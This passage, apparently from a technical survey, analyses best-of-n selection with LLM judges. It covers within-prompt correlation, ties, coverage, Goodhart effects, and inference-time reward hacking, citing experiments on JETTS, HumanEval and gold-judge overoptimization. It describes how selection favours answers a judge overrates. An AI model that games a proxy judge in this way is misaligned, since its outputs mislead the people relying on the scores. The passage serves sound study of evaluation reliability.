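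Developers use overall figures to justify selection. *UniScale* (2026), which proposes a way to choose a model and a sampling method together, reports a correlation of 0.51 between verifier scores and correctness, and an AUC of 0.81, meaning that a correct answer outscores a wrong one 81 percent of the time. The paper presents these figures as evidence that the scores provide a stable signal for selection. Both figures pool 105,840 answers across just 210 questions, so some of the agreement could come from high scores on easy questions.

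The inflation isn't always large. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested a verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix bugs in real software projects. The verifier's AUC was 0.79 across all tasks pooled together and 0.75 within tasks, even though tasks with higher average scores tended to have higher success rates (the correlation was 0.59). Landesberg found a moderate difference on 512 mathematics problems from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, where 70 percent of the variation in correctness was among answers to the same problem. The correlation between the judge's scores and correctness fell from 0.38 overall to 0.30 within problems. The size of this drop depends on how much prompts vary in difficulty and on how closely the judge's scores follow that difficulty.

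### How well the model predicts recovery

Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts. The table compares their measured recovery with the normal model's prediction, which is the within-prompt correlation written as a percentage.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Predicted recovery | Measured recovery | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
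| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 70% | 69.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 42% | 47.7% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 47% | 43.6% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 27% | 23.8% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 23% | 18.6% | 61% |

All five predictions are within about 6 percentage points of the measured value, which is surprisingly close given that four of the judges tied on more than half of all pairs. The overall correlation would have been a less accurate predictor, because it exceeds recovery for every judge. It is well above 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini, although neither recovered half of the possible gain.

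In the main study, GPT-5's recovery was 21 percent, 6 points below the prediction. With 5,000 prompts, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Landesberg suggests that ties, unusual behavior among extreme scores, and noise that varies with answer quality may explain it, but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

Three other data sets show where the prediction works and where it fails. On the mathematics problems, with four answers each, the correlation was 0.30 and the recovery was 32 percent. On HelpSteer2, a set of answers with quality ratings, the correlation was 0.62 and the recovery was 50 percent for best-of-2. On RewardBench 2, the correlation was 0.63 and the recovery was 87 percent.

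The last result is so far off because most RewardBench 2 prompts have one good answer and three bad ones. A judge that scores the good answer 3 and the bad ones 2, 1 and 0 has perfect recovery, but its correlation with quality is only 0.77 because it gives different scores to three equally bad answers. Those differences don't affect which answer it chooses. The normal model is therefore more useful when quality varies by degrees than when a single answer stands out.

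As a rule of thumb, Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The estimates behind this rule are rough. By these estimates, a correlation of 0.17 gives 25 percent recovery, but GPT-5 recovered only 21 percent with a correlation of 0.27.

### What ties cost

When a judge gives several answers the same top score, the final choice among them is random. Iyengar derives a formula for selection with tied scores, and a simple case shows its main consequence. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are right, and that the judge can only pass or fail an answer. It passes 90 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 45 right ones and 30 wrong ones pass, so a random choice among the passing answers is right 60 percent of the time.

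Sampling more answers can't raise accuracy above 60 percent, because the share of passing answers that are wrong stays the same. Accuracy under oracle selection approaches 100 percent. Recovery falls from 30 percent at n = 2 to 22 percent at n = 4 and 20 percent at n = 16, even though the correlation between verdict and correctness stays at 0.35. So when ties are common, recovery at one n doesn't predict recovery at another.

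A judge may be able to tell two answers apart even when it gives them equal scores. To test this, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly and checked the verdicts against those implied by its separate scores.

| Method, best-of-2 | Tied pairs | Correct when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

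The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs with equal scores but different quality labels. When GPT-5 saw both answers together, it chose a side in 97.9 percent of these pairs and was right in 78.5 percent of them. So the judge could detect much that did not show in its separate scores. Across all comparisons, accuracy ranged from 66 percent for pairs with similar labels to 94 percent for pairs with labels far apart. The sample also includes 500 pairs of an ordinary answer and a deliberately unhelpful one, which raise recovery under both methods, so only the difference between the methods is informative.

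A coarse scale is only part of the problem. In a simulation with a fixed amount of judging noise, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels, about as many as GPT-5 used, lowered recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8 percent. Twenty levels would be nearly enough if the judge spread its scores across them. In the main study, two thirds of the pairs tied because similar answers to the same prompt kept receiving the same few scores.

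The advantage of direct comparison disappeared in a stricter test. For each prompt, Landesberg compared four answers in all six possible pairs and set the results against four separate scores.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, full round-robin | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

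The last column approximates a round-robin that uses no more tokens than separate scoring. Both judges did worse with comparisons, even when the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. The samples are small and Landesberg gives no confidence intervals, so the differences of 11 to 14 points may be partly noise. GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was almost four times as high here as in the main study, which suggests that this test was much easier for it. Still, the results don't support the idea that comparisons always beat scores. Forcing a choice helps only if the judge's comparisons are accurate enough, while leaving a tie does no systematic harm.

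### How the pool changes the verdict on a judge

A judge can look much better if the pool includes answers that are easy to reject. Including deliberately unhelpful answers in Landesberg's main data more than tripled recovery. It also raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of untied pairs in the right order from 67.6 to 88.2 percent. GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart. Both figures rose because it ranked the unhelpful answer below the ordinary one in 98.2 percent of the new pairs.

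In the normal model, bad answers increase both σ and r. They raise the gain because avoiding them makes a larger difference, and they raise recovery because they are easy to avoid. Someone who plans to sample from a competent policy will see neither increase. Landesberg therefore recommends testing a judge on answers as similar to one another as those it will face in use.

The most realistic test in the study is also the smallest. One policy, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the quality labels. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2 percent, compared with the 29 percent predicted by the normal model. With so few prompts and answers, the model gives recovery a standard error of roughly 17 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both no benefit and the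 predicted benefit. The test does show that a high overall correlation guarantees little when all the answers come from one policy.

### Ten judges across three domains

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* tests judges more broadly with a benchmark called JETTS. Ten judges (7 to 70 billion parameters) picked among answers that eight policies (6.7 to 72 billion parameters) wrote to prompts from eight data sets covering mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each pool contained one greedy answer and nine sampled ones. The benchmark reports normalized helpfulness, on which 0 matches greedy decoding and 1 matches oracle selection.

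| Method of selection | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

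All ten judges beat random choice, so each has some ability to rank answers. Four did worse than greedy decoding, and even the best judge achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement over it. Themis had the lowest average, perhaps partly because it could only score answers separately. The other judges could compare pairs, which usually gave better results.

The averages hide large differences between domains. Judges improved results most in instruction following, had smaller and mostly positive effects in mathematics, and mostly made results worse in programming. In one programming test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 86.6 percent of the HumanEval+ problems with greedy decoding, while choosing at random from the pool of answers would solve 81.5 percent on average. Oracle selection would have solved 93.9 percent. The best judge in pairwise comparison, SFR-Judge 70B, reached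 84.2 percent, which was 21 percent of the possible gain over random choice but still below greedy decoding.

Neither larger judges nor better instructions solved the problem with code. Helpfulness on code was negative at every ratio of judge size to policy size. Prompts that told SFR-Judge 8B to focus on correctness lowered its results on every math and programming data set, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The judges' training may be part of the cause. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, prompted to act as a judge, did about as well as greedy decoding. Specialized judges of similar size did much better than the Llama model on instruction following but often worse on code.

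The gains in instruction following also call for caution, because they depend on how the benchmark measures quality. The judges helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo evaluates the answers. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, no judging format beat greedy decoding on average. The judges might therefore have learned to recognize answers that another language model rates highly. Selection also improved AlpacaEval scores that correct for length, so a preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain the gains.

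In mathematics, a judge's helpfulness rose with the ratio of its size to the policy's size. At a ratio of about one to ten, helpfulness was negative on average, so an 8-billion-parameter judge generally couldn't improve the answers of a 70-billion-parameter policy. No judge reliably beat majority vote on GSM8K and MATH, the two data sets where the researchers could count matching answers.

RewardBench, an older benchmark made of answer pairs, shows a smaller gap between small and large judges than JETTS does. Skywork-Critic 8B is only 4 percentage points less accurate on RewardBench than the 70-billion-parameter version. A developer with only this result might reasonably choose the smaller model, which is far cheaper to run. In JETTS, the small version's helpfulness was 0.039 and the large version's was 0.177. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so judges can rely on style more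 than they can in JETTS, where each pool comes from one policy.

### Finding the cause of a small gain

A gain of one or two percentage points can result from a weak judge, a pool of answers that differ little in quality, a policy that rarely produces a good answer, or ties. The random and oracle curves help distinguish these causes. The next table gives four of the JETTS results for the judge Skywork-Critic 70B, which compared the ten answers in pairs.

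| Policy and data set | Random | Judge | Oracle | Gain | Possible gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 82.1% | 91.4% | 96.4% | 9.3 | 14.4 | 65% |
| Llama 70B, GSM8K | 95.1% | 96.6% | 98.5% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, hard MATH problems | 17.0% | 24.9% | 47.2% | 7.8 | 30.2 | 26% |
| Qwen 72B, BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 1.0 | 13.9 | 7% |

The judge gained little with both Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, but for different reasons. Llama 70B already solves nearly all the GSM8K problems, so even a perfect judge could add only 3.4 points. With Qwen 72B on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a perfect judge could have added 13.9 points, but this judge added almost none. A better judge would help with Qwen, while a harder set of problems would make a better test with Llama.

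When the random and oracle curves are close together, no judge can gain much over random selection. If both curves are high, the policy is usually right. If both are low, good answers are rare or absent. If both are in the middle, the policy tends to get all its answers to a prompt right or all of them wrong. If quality is scored on a scale, a small gap means the answers to each prompt are about equally good.

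The oracle curve also shows coverage, which is how often the pool contains at least one correct answer. For DeepSeek-Math 7B, the curve ends at 47 percent, so all ten answers were wrong on more than half of the problems. Iyengar writes the success rate of selection as the probability that the pool contains a correct answer times the probability that the judge then picks a correct one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise attributes a sampling method's shortfall to coverage and the verifier's errors together.

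Average accuracy is a poor guide to coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 27 percent of its answers right on 128 problems from MATH. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would contain a correct answer 96 percent of the time. From the success rates on individual problems, Iyengar calculates that the figure is actually 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. With many more samples, coverage reaches 98 percent, but majority vote stays near 43 percent. At that point, the model has produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, and the method of choosing among its answers limits accuracy.

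A judge's task is also harder when right answers are rare. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, and selection picks at random from those that pass. If half of the policy's answers are right and the pool is large, the selected answer is right 90 percent of the time. If only one answer in 100 is right, the wrong answers that pass outnumber the right ones by 11 to 1, and the selected answer is right about 8 percent of the time. The judge makes errors at the same rate in both cases. A low recovery on very hard problems therefore doesn't prove that a judge is worse than one with a high recovery on easier problems, and a fair comparison needs to test both judges on the same pools.

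If the possible gain is large and the judge achieves little of it, the experimenter can check how many answers tie for the top score. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* found that judges often gave 4 or 5 points out of 5 to a large share of the ten answers, and the most lenient gave all ten the same high score. Performance could range from very poor to almost as good as oracle selection, depending on which of the tied answers was selected. To break ties, the experimenter can average several scores per answer or try comparing answers directly.

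If few answers share the top score and recovery is still low in pools with plenty of good answers, the judge is ranking the answers badly. Changing the scale of the scores won't help, and sampling more answers will mostly add cost.

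## Why true quality can peak while the judge's score keeps rising

Sampling more answers takes more compute and can also lower accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues let their verifier choose among more than about 400 solutions per problem, accuracy began to fall. The highest verifier score for each problem could only rise or stay the same, because adding a solution never lowers the maximum.

A rising score is no evidence that the judge is good. If no scores tie, the best of n answers outscores one more sampled answer with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to rank first. The probability is 91 percent for best-of-10 and 98 percent for best-of-64, even if the judge scores answers at random. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that no judge can exceed this rate when its own scores decide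 which answer wins.

### Selection follows the top of the ranking

Let g(s) be the average true quality of the answers that the judge scores at s. Selection depends only on the judge's score, so the expected quality of the selected answer is the average of g over the winning scores. As n grows, the winning scores rise, and the selection curve increasingly reflects the values of g at high scores.

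Percentiles make this exact. Replace each score with u, the share of the policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's percentile therefore has density n u^(n−1), and:

quality of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ g(u) n u^(n−1) du

The median winner is at the 50th percentile of the judge's ranking for n = 1, the 84th for n = 4, the 96th for n = 16 and the 99.7th for n = 256. At n = 256, the winner comes from the lower 95 percent of the ranking about twice in a million trials, so the judge's accuracy in that range no longer matters.

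The start of the curve depends on the whole ranking. Going from one answer to two changes expected quality by twice the covariance between an answer's score percentile and its quality. A good within-prompt correlation therefore implies that the curve rises at first, but it is weak evidence about the curve at large n. At that stage, another sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best. The curve falls when these replacements make the answer worse on average.

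Many judging errors never make true quality fall as n grows. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a constant error leaves the ranking unchanged. In the previous section's normal model, g is a rising straight line, so noise reduces the gain but never reverses it. Errors among low-scoring answers matter only at small n. True quality declines only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them.

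*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares selection to an auction. The highest bidder is often someone who overestimated the item's value, which is known as the winner's curse. Similarly, the highest score in a large pool often belongs to an answer that the judge overrated. This explains why the judge's score overstates true quality, but it doesn't by itself explain why true quality would decline. In the normal model, the winner's score is also inflated, yet the winner's true quality still rises with n.

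### A rare error that wins at large n

Suppose that 69 percent of a policy's answers to a prompt are plainly wrong and the judge scores them 0. Another 30 percent are correct and score 1. The last 1 percent are wrong in a way that the judge mistakes for excellence, and they score 2. Selection returns a correct answer if the pool contains at least one correct answer and none of the overrated ones, so:

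accuracy = 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ

| n | Plainly wrong | Correct | Wrong but overrated | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 23% | 73% | 4% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2% | 88% | 10% | 1.07 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 85% | 15% | 1.15 |
| 64 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 1.47 |
| 256 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 1.92 |

Accuracy peaks at n = 10. Up to that point, extra samples mostly replace plainly wrong answers with correct ones. After it, almost every pool already contains a correct answer, and extra samples mainly add chances to draw a wrong answer that the judge overrates. At n = 256, the selected answers are much less accurate than randomly chosen ones, even though the judge's average score has risen at every step.

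This judge is excellent by ordinary measures. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it scores the correct one higher 98.6 percent of the time. A test on random pairs would hardly reveal the flaw, nor would a selection test that stopped at n = 10.

Making the error ten times rarer moves the peak surprisingly little but makes the decline after it much slower. If 0.1 percent of answers are overrated and 69.9 percent are plainly wrong, accuracy peaks at about 98 percent near n = 16 and falls to 50 percent at about n = 690, compared with n = 69 in the original example. At n = 32 accuracy is still 97 percent, so a test with 32 answers per prompt would show a drop of only about one point from the peak, which sampling error could easily hide.

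Khalaf and colleagues built a similar flaw into an experiment. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, and scored them with a reward model of the same size. For most answers, they made the judge's score equal to true quality. Within a chosen top share of the scores, they reversed the relationship, so higher scores meant lower quality. As n grew, true quality under best-of-n selection rose and then fell. Even when they reversed only the top 5 percent, a more cautious selection method did about 10 percent better than best-of-n from around n = 50.

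True quality can also peak early without a planted error. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) reports a decline beyond n = 32 for a reward model trained on little data.

### Pass-or-fail judges level off

A judge that only passes or fails answers gives no extreme scores for selection to favor, so its selection curve levels off, as in the earlier example of tied scores. The curve levels off at the judge's precision, the share of passing answers that are correct. If 30 percent of answers are correct, and the judge passes 90 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones, its precision is 27/34, or about 79 percent.

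Selection reaches this ceiling quickly. If the pick is random whenever no answer passes, accuracy rises from 30 percent for a single answer to 47 percent for best-of-2, 65 percent for best-of-4, 77 percent for best-of-8 and 79 percent from best-of-16 onward.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this ceiling in programming. They sampled programs until one passed the unit tests, which amounts to picking a random passing program. The judge was the original test set of HumanEval or MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They measured true quality with extended versions of the same benchmarks, which have many more tests. On HumanEval, they drew at least 200 programs per task from each model.

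Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For several of these models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so drawing more samples could not close the gap. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the argument applies to any policy whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

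Some of the faulty programs passed because the original tests didn't include the inputs they got wrong. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program converted decimals to integers, but it passed the original tests because those contained only integers. Another program failed on an empty list, which the original tests didn't include.

Rejecting correct answers is a smaller problem if the judge never passes a wrong one. If a proof checker rejects a valid proof, for instance, the policy just needs more attempts. With a judge that sometimes passes wrong answers, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling. In the example above, cutting the pass rate of correct answers from 90 to 45 percent reduces precision from 79 to 66 percent.

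Even with a pass-or-fail judge, more attempts can become harmful if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, a faulty program that passed a penalty, and a value of 0 if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

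This result is surprising at first because each attempt is independent of the ones before it. It occurs because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 60 percent of attempts correct and no false passes. On the other half, 1 percent of attempts are correct and 3 percent are wrong but pass. The table shows the average value per task with a penalty of 4.

| Maximum attempts | Correct result | Faulty result | Average value |
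|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 43.0% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 51.8% | 6.9% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 62.3% | 36.9% | −0.85 |

The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks. Later attempts go almost entirely to the hard tasks, where three passes in four are false. Accuracy keeps rising, so value peaks because of the penalty. The size of the effect varies by model. Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes increased sharply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

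### How far selection moves the answers

The formula from the first section for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the winner's percentile. An ordinary answer's percentile has density 1 and the winner's has density n u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) over winners. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 1.84 nats.

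Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a policy gives two answers with equal probability, and the judge scores one higher. Best-of-n soon returns that answer almost every time, and further samples change little. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

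The derivation assumes that percentiles are continuous, which fails when the policy repeats itself. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and δ = one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is usually accurate for them, but it can be far off for one-word answers or multiple-choice letters.

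Ties have a similar effect. Suppose selection breaks ties at random in the example with overrated answers. At n = 256, the true divergence is 4.08 nats, while the formula gives 4.55. The true divergence can never exceed log 100, or 4.61 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that gives only overrated answers, since these had a probability of 1 in 100 before selection.

More generally, concentrating entirely on a kind of answer with initial probability p requires a divergence of at least log(1/p) nats. A limit on divergence therefore keeps selection from concentrating on very rare errors, but not on common ones. Wahi similarly points out that a small shift can exploit an error close to the policy's usual answers, while a large shift can be harmless if the judge remains accurate in that direction.

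### The possible shapes of a selection curve

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes. Each reflects how average quality changes from the bottom of the judge's ranking to the top.

| Quality from lowest to highest score | Selection curve | Name used by Khalaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
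| Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Falls | Immediate decline |

A real curve starts at n = 1, so for the two mixed shapes it may not include the first phase. For example, if quality peaks near the bottom of the ranking, even best-of-2 can be worse than a random answer.

The least familiar shape is a fall in accuracy followed by a rise. It can occur when a judge ranks ordinary answers badly but recognizes rare excellent ones. Suppose 30 percent of answers are correct but get the judge's lowest scores, 69 percent are wrong and get higher scores, and 1 percent are correct and get the top scores. Accuracy falls from 31 percent for a single answer to 5 percent at n = 4, then climbs to 92 percent at n = 256. A test that used only small values of n would make this judge look bad and the judge with the rare error look good.

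The curve can change direction more than once, although the paper's main theorem rules this out for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose that answers are correct if the judge ranks them between the 50th and 60th percentiles or above the 99th, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy rises from 11 percent at n = 1 to 13 percent at n = 2, falls to 9 percent at n = 7, and then climbs toward 100 percent. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

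For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if average quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. The example with 1 percent overrated answers meets this condition, since quality rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The paper also gives a shortcut for classifying curves by the slope of quality at the two ends of the ranking. The shortcut requires quality to vary smoothly and can't classify this example, where quality is flat at both ends.

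A benchmark curve averages over many prompts, so it can change direction twice more easily than the curve for a single prompt. The judge may pick overrated answers on some prompts and rare good answers on others. The average can then rise, dip and recover, even if each prompt's own curve changes direction only once. A decline between two values of n therefore doesn't prove that larger pools will always be worse.

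### Coverage and the size of the judge's error

The shape of g is hard to measure at the very top, where answers are rare. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask what can be guaranteed from two simpler quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square difference between the judge's score and true quality over ordinary samples from the policy. The other is coverage, or how readily the policy produces good answers.

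The coverage coefficient C measures how well the policy π covers the answers of a better policy, π*. It is the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over answers y written by π*, and a lower value means better coverage. If π* always gives one particular answer, and π gives that answer 2 percent of the time, C is 50.

With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most:

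C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

This bound applies when n exceeds roughly C log(1/ε). As n grows, the left term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of π*, but the right term grows because the pool is also more likely to contain an answer that the judge badly overrates.

The square root arises because the judge's errors can be concentrated in a few answers. If they all fall on a fraction 1/n of the answers, each error can be as large as ε√n while the average squared error stays at ε². A pool of n answers contains at least one of these misjudged answers about 63 percent of the time.

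The example with overrated answers is close to this worst case. If we rescale the judge's scores so that plainly wrong answers get 0, correct ones 1 and overrated ones just above 1, the scores are almost exactly right for 99 percent of answers, and ε is about 0.1. At n = 100, ε√n reaches 1, the full range of quality, and accuracy in the example has dropped to 37 percent.

Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a shortfall that scales as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't guarantee anything better in general, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01 and coverage is good, the two shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes close to the better rate if the ratio π*(y|x)/π(y|x) is bounded for every answer, not just on average.

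These are worst-case results. The proof that the loss can grow as ε√n constructs a bad case for each n, so it doesn't imply that a particular judge's curve must fall. A judge with the same ε but evenly spread errors could keep making better selections as n grows. The theorem does show that a small average error doesn't guarantee that large n is safe.

Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of best-of-n to its use of n to set both how many answers are available and how strongly it favors high scores. Their alternative accepts each sampled answer with a probability that rises with its score, and a separate setting limits how much more often than usual it can return any answer. As a result, extra samples can't push its guaranteed quality below a fixed level. In tests on GSM8K, its accuracy held up as n grew, while the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell.

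### Errors with heavy and light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the judge's score as true quality plus an error, and examines the true quality of answers whose scores exceed a very high threshold. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

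Suppose the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of answers scoring above the threshold returns to the policy's ordinary average as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

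For instance, suppose quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has variance 3 and follows either a normal distribution or the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Judge's score | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | about 0.4 |
| 40 | 10 | about 0.1 |

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from both unusually good quality and a large error, because either one alone would have to be even more extreme. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is more likely to be the cause, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

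Judge errors that are independent of answer quality can cancel the benefit of selection but can't make it worse than random choice. If every answer's error comes from the same distribution, a better answer is still at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold. So if a selection curve falls clearly below its value at n = 1, the judge's errors must favor bad answers. In the example with 1 percent overrated answers, every large positive error belongs to a wrong answer.

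Even light-tailed errors can limit quality as the judge's score rises, if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The judge makes normally distributed errors on answers with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. If those errors have a standard deviation greater than 1, almost all very high scores go to answers in that range. Raising the minimum score for selecting an answer then can't raise average quality beyond 1, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

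Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. A search for texts with very high scores also found no sign of a heavy tail. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, because Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization with similar models.

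Compressing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem for best-of-n selection, because the scores stay in the same order. In reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters, a bounded reward can prevent the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe.

### When a finite number of samples is best

True quality can also peak without rare blunders if the judge gives its highest score to a slightly wrong answer. Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is 0. The policy's answers average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge gives higher scores to answers closer to 1. With more samples, the selected answer moves from around −2 toward 1, passing 0 on the way. Its average squared error falls from 5 for a single answer to about 0.25 at around 30 samples, then rises toward 1.

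*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes a more general version. The policy is a linear regression model trained on noisy data, and the judge scores an answer by its squared distance from the judge's own prediction. The selection rule picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 0 this becomes best-of-n, and at very high T it becomes random choice.

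More samples always reduce the error if the judge's predictions are close enough to the truth, but if they are far enough away, the error is smallest at a finite number of samples. The formula for that number assumes a high temperature, so it doesn't apply directly to best-of-n. In simulations, lowering the temperature shrank the set of judges for which more samples always help. A judge can therefore be safe with soft selection at any n and still cause true quality to decline under best-of-n.

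Slides on the same work by Halder and Pehlevan (2026) give two conditions that apply to any task and judge. Soft selection helps at first if higher scores go with lower loss. A finite optimum can arise if loss is also higher among answers whose scores are far from the average. Both conditions hold when a judge is right about most answers but wrong about those with extreme scores.

Halder and Pehlevan tested their predictions on GSM8K with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a simple grading prompt, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples. When the judge was a specialized mathematics verifier, the error fell almost steadily as samples were added. These results match the predictions only qualitatively. For a perfect judge, the regression model predicts that error shrinks as 1/n², but the fitted exponents for two language models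 were 0.187 and 0.063 rather than 2. Halder and Pehlevan attribute the slower improvement to poorer coverage near the right answer.

Finding the best n for a real judge requires some measurements of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a sample of answers with both judge scores and true quality, converts the scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which expected quality stops rising. It can also set the temperature for soft selection. The method assumes that the quality curve has a single peak, and it needs enough graded answers near the top of the judge's ranking. At n = 100, most of the winners come from the top 1 percent, which contains only 10 of 1,000 graded answers to a prompt.

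## Overoptimization curves measured in experiments

Following a selection curve past its peak takes many thousands of graded answers, more than human raters can reasonably supply, so the largest experiments use gold judges instead. Gao and colleagues established this approach in a 2022 paper, and later studies still compare their results with its curves.

### A gold judge in place of people

The experiment followed the usual steps of RLHF, with a gold judge in place of human labelers. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold judge always preferred the answer with the higher gold score. The team generated 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized against each reward model, once with best-of-n selection and once with PPO, while tracking the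 proxy score and the gold score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

This pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. The next table covers one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter reward model as the judge.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
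| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

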